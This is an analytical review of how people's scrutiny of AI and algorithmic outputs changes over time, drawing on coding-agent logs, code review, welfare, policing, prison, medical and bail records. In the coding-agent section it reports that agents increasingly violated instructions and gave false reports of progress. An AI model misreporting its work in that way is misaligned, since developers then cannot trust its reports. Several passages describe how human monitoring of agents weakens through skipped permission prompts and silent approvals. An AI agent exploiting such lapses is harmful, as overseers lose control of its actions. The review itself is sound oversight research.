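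Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. Comparing the same people's early and late sessions would show whether their use of it changed with experience.

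Anthropic mentions two further explanations. Claude Code asks for permission by default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Better agents can also reduce interventions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded. If it judged correctly, staff stepped in less because they had less to correct.

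### Pushback once the work is visible

In the SWE-chat logs, developers using Claude Code still objected to about half of the agent's turns. Baumann and colleagues found that they interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in a message after 45.7%. A model labelled the messages, and correcting for its errors lowers the pushback share to about 43%, assuming it was equally accurate for pushback and for other messages.

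Both rates stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others.

A stable average can hide a decline in how often individual developers object. The number of projects in SWE-chat grew from 205 in April to 707 in September, so newcomers who objected often could have offset earlier users who had stopped objecting. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they may supervise agents more closely than most.

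In these records, people also object to plans unusually often. Presenting a finished plan makes up about 0.15% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions, about 100 times its usual share. Some of these may be rejected plans that the log counts as interruptions. Either way, the pattern is consistent with the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject.

Pushback mostly concerns problems that a developer can see, such as a button in the wrong place. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of saved code in sessions where the agent wrote almost everything, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote the code together. Developers also kept more of the agent's lines in the first kind of session, 65.0% compared with 55.9%. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean better output or less scrutiny. The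 security figures fit less scrutiny better, though the kinds of projects may also have differed.

Over a longer period, pushback appears to have become rarer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an early version of SWE-chat. They counted episodes in which a developer's objection showed that the agent had departed from her instructions or intentions. The number of these episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

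Better agents are a plausible reason. Faulty code made up a shrinking share of the episodes, while violated instructions and false reports of progress made up a growing share. We would expect this if agents improved faster at programming than at following instructions. But this method misses any error that nobody objects to, so it can't show whether agents made fewer errors or developers objected to fewer of them. Developers may fix small bugs themselves without telling the agent.

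Later months also contain a larger share of sessions from command-line tools, which had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 for agents built into code editors. The overall average would therefore have fallen even if the rate for each group had stayed the same.

If developers stopped objecting, many errors would probably remain. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself.

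### Reviewers who approve more of the agents' code

The best evidence on how individuals change comes from people who review agents' pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers in public software projects over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews. The study split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

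The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half, 28% less often and 20% equally often. Many reviews consist only of comments, so a review without approval isn't necessarily a rejection.

Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into tenths, from the reviewers' earliest to their latest. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on individual lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

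Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely cause, though they acknowledge having no measure of code quality. The table compares their findings with the main rival explanation, that agents wrote better code as the year went on.

| Finding | Would habituation explain it? | Would better agents explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approved more | Yes | Yes |
| They wrote fewer comments | Yes, if they read less | Yes, because there was less to criticise |
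| Approval of human-written code did not rise | Yes, if they relaxed only towards agents | Yes |
| Agents' pull requests did not get smaller | Yes | Yes, since better code need not be shorter |
| Approval rose by a similar amount for three different agents | Yes | Yes, if all three improved |

None of these findings can be used to distinguish habituation from better agents, though some rule out other explanations. Reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests also hadn't become easier just by being shorter.

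Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more of their code but inspect it just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment. The reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most, but people probably comment less on code they approve, whatever their reasons for approving it.

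They also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time by fitting a statistical model for each reviewer. Experience predicted approval and the date hardly did. But a reviewer's review count rises with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for telling the two effects apart.

The median time until a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This measure includes the time a pull request waits before anyone opens it, so the increase may reflect a growing backlog. To find out whether scrutiny fell, researchers would have to re-review a sample of early and late approvals or trace which of them later caused faults.

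### A company that doubled its output

A growing workload can reduce scrutiny even if reviewers' attitudes don't change. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (sets of changes added to the shared code) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

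By the end, output per active developer had roughly doubled. Pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
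| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests than before, but this does not seem to reflect a loss of interest, because they commented on more pull requests in total. For every 1,000 pull requests before, there were 3,100 afterwards. The number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 390 to 650, while the number without one quadrupled from about 610 to 2,450.

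Individual reviewers show the same pattern. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the remaining code without comment. Some may have read the code before silently approving it.

Reviewers paid at least as much attention to pull requests labelled as AI-written as to others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion, and were no less likely to receive a human review. If trust in AI had caused the decline, reviewers should have spent less effort on these pull requests.

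Management also caused part of the fall in human review. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through automated review and approval. A log would show the same fall if people had lost interest.

The decline in human review did not lead to a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a team undoes only the mistakes it notices, and He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, including no limits on staff spending on AI tools.

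### Why people skip steps and still contest results

Developers can reasonably pay more attention to plans than to individual steps, based on the rule for when a check is worth its cost. Suppose a developer's time costs €1 a minute.

| | Reading a permission prompt | Reading a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time and cost | 30 seconds, €0.50 | 3 minutes, €3 |
| Chance that something is wrong | 0.05% | 40% |
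| Chance that she notices | 50% | 80% |
| Loss if she misses it | €400 | €30 of extra work |
| Expected saving | €0.10 | €9.60 |

On these numbers, she should read the plan and skip the prompt. But if the rare bad command would destroy customer data worth €100,000, reading each prompt would save €25 on average, which is well worth 30 seconds. Prompts look the same whether the possible loss is small or large, so a developer who has learned to skip them will probably skip the dangerous one too.

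This account fits Anthropic's estimate that people in Claude Code sessions make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. In Vella and Blincoe (2026), *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, engineers who answered two questionnaires six months apart reported a shift from writing code to directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. People whose work shifts toward supervising AI have to choose which of its output to examine.

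The same person can check a coding agent's results carefully but approve its steps with little scrutiny. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without a close look. This is limited evidence of carelessness, because that type could be something as harmless as reading ordinary project files, and the answers are self-reported. Still, it is the most direct evidence that one person can have both habits, since the other studies compare different groups of people.

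Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved agents' actions without looking closely more often than those who hadn't. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and grow more tired of approval prompts.

A developer can contest results instead of approving each step only if the result reveals the mistake. If the agent builds the date filter incorrectly, she will probably notice when she tries it. But if it deletes a file or exposes a password along the way, the finished code may look perfect, as Wu and colleagues point out. She could prevent such damage by interrupting the agent, but only if she is watching. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in 1,000 Claude Code turns grew from at least 25 minutes to at least 45, long enough for most people to turn to other work.

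## What records show in hospitals, courts, public agencies and support desks

Job counsellors, police officers and judges often can't test an output the way a developer can test the finished code of an agent that worked alone, because the right decision may never become clear. Disagreeing can also require a written justification or a supervisor's approval. In records from these workplaces, people rejected from under 1% to about 80% of outputs. Many of the systems are older and use fixed formulas, so these records may be a poor guide to how people treat language models.

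### Poland's job centres

Until 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm based on 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. A formula then produced a proposed profile, which was one of three categories of support. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, and most offices had almost nothing to offer them.

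Counsellors could change the proposed profiles, but they accepted 99.4% of them in the first six months, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* About half of the counsellors never changed a profile, and in almost a third of the offices nobody did.

A counsellor could accept a profile with no extra work, but to change one she had to type a justification, and she saw a green warning that the system registers every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. A two-minute justification would have made the interview almost 40% longer. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote a study of the system for the digital rights group Panoptykon, says in AlgorithmWatch's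 *Poland* that staff also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

These counsellors never had a habit of objecting. Corrections seem to have become more common in later years, though they stayed below 4%.

The log also omits disagreements that counsellors settled before the formula ran. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought a homeless person's only problem was having no address. Others made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the formula proposed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that even staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

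In a 2019 survey of one counsellor at each of 190 offices, 58% said they always or usually corrected a profile that seemed wrong, and 33% said they usually or always left it unchanged. Counsellors changed fewer than 4% of all profiles. If they corrected six in ten of the profiles they thought were wrong, they thought fewer than 7% of all profiles were wrong. Either they were satisfied with most profiles or they overstated how often they corrected profiles that seemed wrong.

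Nobody can calculate a catch rate for this system, because it had no independent standard for the right profile. The ministry had tuned the formula to put fixed shares of people in each group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues also found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied the statistical model. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

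### Spain's scores for domestic violence and prisons

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will abuse his partner or former partner again. An officer answers a list of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score that determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater.

Spanish police officers keep VioGén's automatic risk score in about 95% of cases. This figure comes from a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), and it also appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021. Officials gave the same figure in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Officers' behaviour may have hardly changed in ten years, or the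 later accounts may be repeating the old number.

Some women were killed after officers kept their VioGén risk score unchanged. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the woman's score had been negligible or low. These figures don't show how often officers should have raised a score. About 14% of women with a low score reported further harm, so most officers who accepted a low score saw no later report of harm.

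Catalonia's prisons have used a similar tool, RisCanvi, for more than a decade. Staff assess each prisoner every six months, and the result informs decisions on leave and parole. About 100 "validators" decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' level matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

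RisCanvi's published accuracy figures let us work out how many errors the validators could have corrected. According to a 2014 report, the tool rated 77% of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11% of prisoners reoffended. The table applies these rates to 1,000 prisoners.

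| RisCanvi's rating | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 84 | 383 |
| Low risk | 25 | 508 |

In hindsight, 408 of the 1,000 ratings were wrong (383 + 25). If validators depart from the algorithm in at most 5% of cases, they can correct no more than 50 of these errors, or 12%. Judging the ratings in hindsight is harsh, because someone rated as medium risk may well not reoffend, and a validator can't know that in advance. The tool has also changed since 2014. But it is hard to explain by the tool's accuracy alone why validators agree with it 95% of the time.

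Some of this agreement may not be deference, since the judge's decisions in the Wisconsin bail trial usually matched the formula's recommendation even when the judge had not seen it. No comparable figure seems to exist for Catalonia.

Staff also often failed to use RisCanvi. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in a violent incident between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time because staff had either not done one or let it expire, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). A report by the firm Dribia recommended replacing the tool with a modern AI system or at least evaluating the current models, according to Euronews (2024). The Catalan government planned an update for 2025.

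### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

The Polish and Spanish records show how often officials left a score unchanged, but not whether they were more likely to reject a wrong score than a correct one. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study this.

In August 2016, the county began showing its hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 when someone reported possible child abuse or neglect. The worker decided whether to investigate. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

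For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some facts about families, so some workers saw wrong scores. Most of these scores were close to the right ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers did. They analyzed 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

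| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation, all cases | Mandatory in some cases but not others | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Not mandatory | 57% |
| A score from 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score from 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

Workers overrode 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels and 34% of all such labels, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. They could tell wrong labels from correct ones, but not very well. Overriding a correct label wasn't necessarily a mistake, because risk is only one reason to investigate a family.

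The hotline workers were better at recognising scores that were too low. Among cases where investigation should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. They had evidently picked out families with real problems. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered the family services in more than half of those where the score was too low and in 15% of the rest.

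Workers may not have noticed the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could open the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well, which matters for any agency whose experienced staff are about to retire.

After the tool was introduced, the share of the highest-risk cases that workers investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The increase was sudden, not a gradual move towards compliance, and it lasted until the data end in December 2017. The county has since repaired the fault.

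### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

A tired employee at a job centre accepts the output because that is easiest, but the easiest response to a medical alert is to dismiss it. A clinician who has stopped reading alerts therefore has a high dispute rate, and a manager who looked only at that rate might think the clinician was unusually critical.

Clinicians use the term alert fatigue for responding less to alerts when there are too many of them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The alerts followed fixed rules and did not use AI in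 today's sense.

The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and almost no drug warnings. The acceptance rate was about 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. If a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, she acts on 0.6. With four reminders she would accept 14% and act on 0.56, and with five she would accept 9.8% and act on 0.49. On these figures, adding reminders reduces the total number clinicians act on. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may also have patients who are harder to treat.

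Many alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The clinician's first response largely predicted the later ones.

| Type of alert | Repeats dismissed if she dismissed the first | Repeats dismissed if she accepted the first |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Drug warnings | 99.9% | 58.4% |

Dismissing a repeated warning can be sensible. If a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble, the tenth warning about them adds nothing. Ancker and colleagues did not judge which dismissals were right, so their figures can't show how many important warnings clinicians missed.

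The researchers also tested whether clinicians respond less to a new alert as the months pass, which would suggest habituation. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had a response rate that peaked early and then fell. Patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, which may explain the fall. Responses to two other reminders rose slowly and then declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

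In an earlier randomised trial, alerts asked physicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Perhaps people tire sooner of requests that do little for the patient in front of them. The New York clinicians also received thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been used to alerts long before the new ones arrived.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's record, because they have opened it to do something else. Some said they felt no alert fatigue because their alerts were so poor that they didn't rely on them.

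### Drafts of messages and medical notes

Many clinicians now receive AI-written drafts of replies to patients. They can ignore a draft and write their own reply, which is often less work than correcting it. At a large health system in New York City, 75 professionals used 19.4% of their drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the instructions to the model. The decline in rejections looks justified, though staff had also had more time to get used to the tool.

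Clinicians who ignore most drafts may still overlook mistakes in the ones they use. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

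The physicians weren't treating real patients, so they had less reason to be careful than at work. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, which should have made the errors easier to catch than if they had been rare.

People can use few AI drafts and still catch few of the errors in them, because they reject drafts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-written replies, found that few clinicians in real pilots used the drafts and that nearly all drafts needed edits. The drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. A doctor who deletes a draft because it is too long may never have compared its contents with the patient's record.

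Correcting AI drafts can use up the time the drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports this finding from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The longer corrections take, the more tempting it is to send a draft uncorrected.

AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the medical note leave doctors less choice, because every visit needs a note. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use such tools, 41% said they correct nearly all notes and 16% a tenth or fewer. But 44% said they find errors in only 10% to 30% of notes, so many of the corrections probably concern style. Half considered the errors minor or insignificant.

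Having a person check medical notes can improve them. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites a study of speech recognition in which human checks reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions are hard to notice, because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page.

It is less clear whether doctors edit AI-drafted notes less after months of use. According to *For the record*, studies rarely measure how much editing the notes require. A pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* tracked the share of text that 31 physicians edited in 7,545 notes, but it ran for two months, which is too short to show a lasting change. Hospitals could find out by storing each draft with the signed version and comparing how much each doctor edited early and later notes.

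### Judges and corrections staff

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after a 2011 law that made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. The law changed how judges set bail at first, but the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. If judges had become complacent, they should have followed the risk score more over time.

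The records don't show why judges came to follow the tool less. They may have lost confidence in it after seeing released defendants commit new crimes, or they may never have agreed with it and complied only while the law was new. Unlike a Polish job counsellor, a judge has the professional standing to disregard a recommendation.

Judges also differ widely in how often they follow risk assessment tools. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Kentucky in which judges in counties with more white residents followed the tool more often. Judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for black defendants than for white ones, and a statewide average would hide both patterns.

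In Maryland, human errors made some sentencing recommendations too high or too low. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

Prison and probation staff in Ontario overrode a risk score in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised it, according to *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. That is about 145 increases and 9 reductions per 1,000 cases. A plausible explanation is fear of blame, since an official who lowers a score may have to answer for a later crime, while few people will notice an unnecessary restriction. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found no improvement in predictions when US federal probation officers overrode scores.

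### Support and security desks

Customer support is the clearest case of people following an AI more over time and doing better work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 support agents at a business software company. Agents got an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and an agent who disagreed with a suggestion typed her own reply instead.

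Support agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the AI assistant. They followed about 38% of its suggestions. Experienced agents followed fewer than newcomers at first, but both groups followed more over the months. Agents who followed more suggestions also had larger productivity gains.

This trust looks justified, because agents often find out within minutes whether a reply has solved the customer's problem. But adherence figures don't show which suggestions were wrong, so agents may also have accepted more bad ones. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, possibly because they accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written themselves.

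Security analysts seem to use AI more as a reference work than as an adviser. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at a security operations centre (a team that monitors computer networks for attacks) asked a language model over ten months. Most were requests to explain technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve a piece of writing. Conversations usually lasted one to three messages. Analysts rarely left the decision about a threat to the model.

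Some of the analysts came to use the model routinely, but this does not show that they questioned its outputs more critically. An analyst who asks what a command does is requesting an output rather than challenging one. To measure disputes, researchers would have to see whether the analyst checked the explanation and what she did if it was wrong.

### What explains the differences

The table compares the settings that have a rough figure for how often people turned down an output. An unused draft or suggestion isn't always a dispute, because people may find it quicker to write their own.

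| Setting | Feedback on errors | Stakes of an error | Effort of disagreeing | Error rate | Outputs turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Little | Loss of support | Written reason | No agreed standard | 0.6% at first, later under 4% |
| VioGén | Only if violence is reported | Injury or death | Raising the score | Unknown | About 5% |
| RisCanvi | Only after release or an incident | New crimes or needless detention | Choosing another level | About 41% in hindsight | At most 5% |
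| Allegheny, "mandatory" cases | From investigations | Harm to a child or a needless investigation | Supervisor's approval | Some labels wrong | 34% |
| New York clinics, reminders | Slow | Missed care | One click | Unknown | About 80% |
| New York hospital, drafts | If the patient replies | Wrong medical advice | Writing a reply | Unknown | About 80% |
| Support desk | Within minutes | An unsolved problem | Typing a reply | Unknown | About 62% |

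Effort explains part of the pattern. People rejected most outputs where they could do so with a click or a short reply, and very few where they had to justify the rejection in writing. The Home Office's immigration tool also requires reasons only for rejections, but the effect of this requirement on acceptance is unknown. Allegheny is an exception. Workers there overrode a third of the "mandatory" labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Their supervisors must have approved overrides often, while some Polish managers discouraged them. How a supervisor usually responds may matter more than the extra step of getting approval.

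High stakes alone don't make people dispute AI outputs more. A mistake can lead to a death in both VioGén and Allegheny, yet officials changed about 5% of VioGén's scores and overrode 34% of Allegheny's strictest labels. Access to other evidence is a more likely reason for the difference. Allegheny's workers could consult records that the fault had not affected, and they had experience deciding without a score. But the police officers who use VioGén also talk to the woman whose risk they assess, so access to other evidence can't be the whole explanation.

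There is less evidence on feedback. Support agents get the fastest feedback, and over time they followed the AI more and their work improved, as one would expect if they were learning when to trust it. But this is only one case, and support agents also differ from police officers in most other ways.

Hardly anyone measures error rates, so they can explain little. The New York hospital comes closest to a test, since its staff used more drafts after the drafts improved. A stronger test would be to give the improved drafts to a random half of the staff first, to rule out growing familiarity with the tool as the cause.

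The effect of experience also varies. Support agents followed the AI more over time, Kentucky's judges followed their tool less, and responses to most new reminders in the New York clinics showed no steady trend. Polish counsellors corrected more profiles in later years than at the start, though still very few.

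## What less questioning does to the quality of oversight

The most direct harm from less questioning is that more wrong outputs get past the operator. Their share is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors she misses:

errors that pass = e × (1 − h)

Suppose the insurer's AI improves while its reviewers pay less attention, and an update later undoes the improvement. In the table, reviewers are assumed to dispute 2% of correct outputs at the start and 1.6% afterwards.

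| | Error rate | Catch rate | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Errors that pass per 1,000 outputs | Dispute rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8% | 75% | 60 | 20 | 7.8% |
| After the AI improves | 2% | 25% | 5 | 15 | 2.1% |
| After the AI slips back | 8% | 25% | 20 | 60 | 3.5% |

When the AI improves, fewer errors pass than at the start, so a manager who looks only at results sees progress. But the reviewers now catch only 25% of errors. If they still caught 75%, 5 errors would pass instead of 15. At the lower catch rate, the insurer lets more errors through than at the start whenever the AI's error rate exceeds about 2.7%.

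The slip is also harder to notice. It raises the dispute rate from 2.1% to 3.5%, which could be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. With attentive reviewers, the rate would have risen from 3.5% to 7.8%.

### When a dispute makes things worse

Reviewers can also dispute correct outputs. If a colleague looks at each dispute before anything changes, a mistaken one costs little more than time. If the reviewer's override is final, it replaces a right decision with a wrong one. Assuming that justified overrides always lead to the right decision, reviewers reduce the number of wrong decisions only if

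e × h > (1 − e) × f.

Reviewers who catch 75% of errors and dispute 2% of correct outputs easily improve on the AI alone when its error rate is 8%. Per 1,000 outputs, they correct 60 wrong decisions and spoil 18 right ones. At an error rate of 2%, they correct 15 and spoil about 20, which raises the total number of mistakes from 20 to about 25. The reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but at the lower error rate they have fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil.

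The condition gives missed errors and mistaken overrides equal weight. If a missed error does far more harm, the reviewers may still be worth having.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Real overrides can fail the same test. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence, and recommended release or detention before trial. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

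A judge who releases few people will see little misconduct, even if her judgement is poor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The outcomes in those judges' cases show roughly how defendants below that score generally behave when released.

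By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the remaining 10% did better. On average, overrides by the judges who did worse raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar records, so counting overrides would not have revealed who they were. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested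 for a serious violent offence while on release.

The judges had little opportunity to learn anything new about a defendant because they generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. An insurance reviewer who phones the plumber may have more to add. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to determine which of them should keep the power to override.

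Fewer overrides don't necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before an election. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

### Whether people and AI do better together

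Experiments in other fields also suggest that giving a person the final say can lower accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. A positive value means the human-AI combination did better.

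| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, AI usually helped people, but the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

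If that is right, giving operators the final say on every output becomes less useful as AI overtakes them. But these figures describe average performance, while oversight often exists to prevent rare but serious errors. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth employing if she stops one disastrous payment. Most of the experiments also involved choosing between fixed options. For tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever of them did better alone (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

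Most participants also had little opportunity to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials without practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each trial.

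Results tended to be better when people received feedback, with an effect size (g) of +0.12 compared with −0.17 without it, although the difference is uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its outputs (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Insurance reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, so their work is more like the experiments without feedback.

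### Skills that fade without practice

Paying attention again may not restore the catch rate if reviewers have lost the skill to recognise errors. The calculations so far have assumed that it could.

The best-known test case is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Experienced doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but still performed some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before it was introduced and some after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

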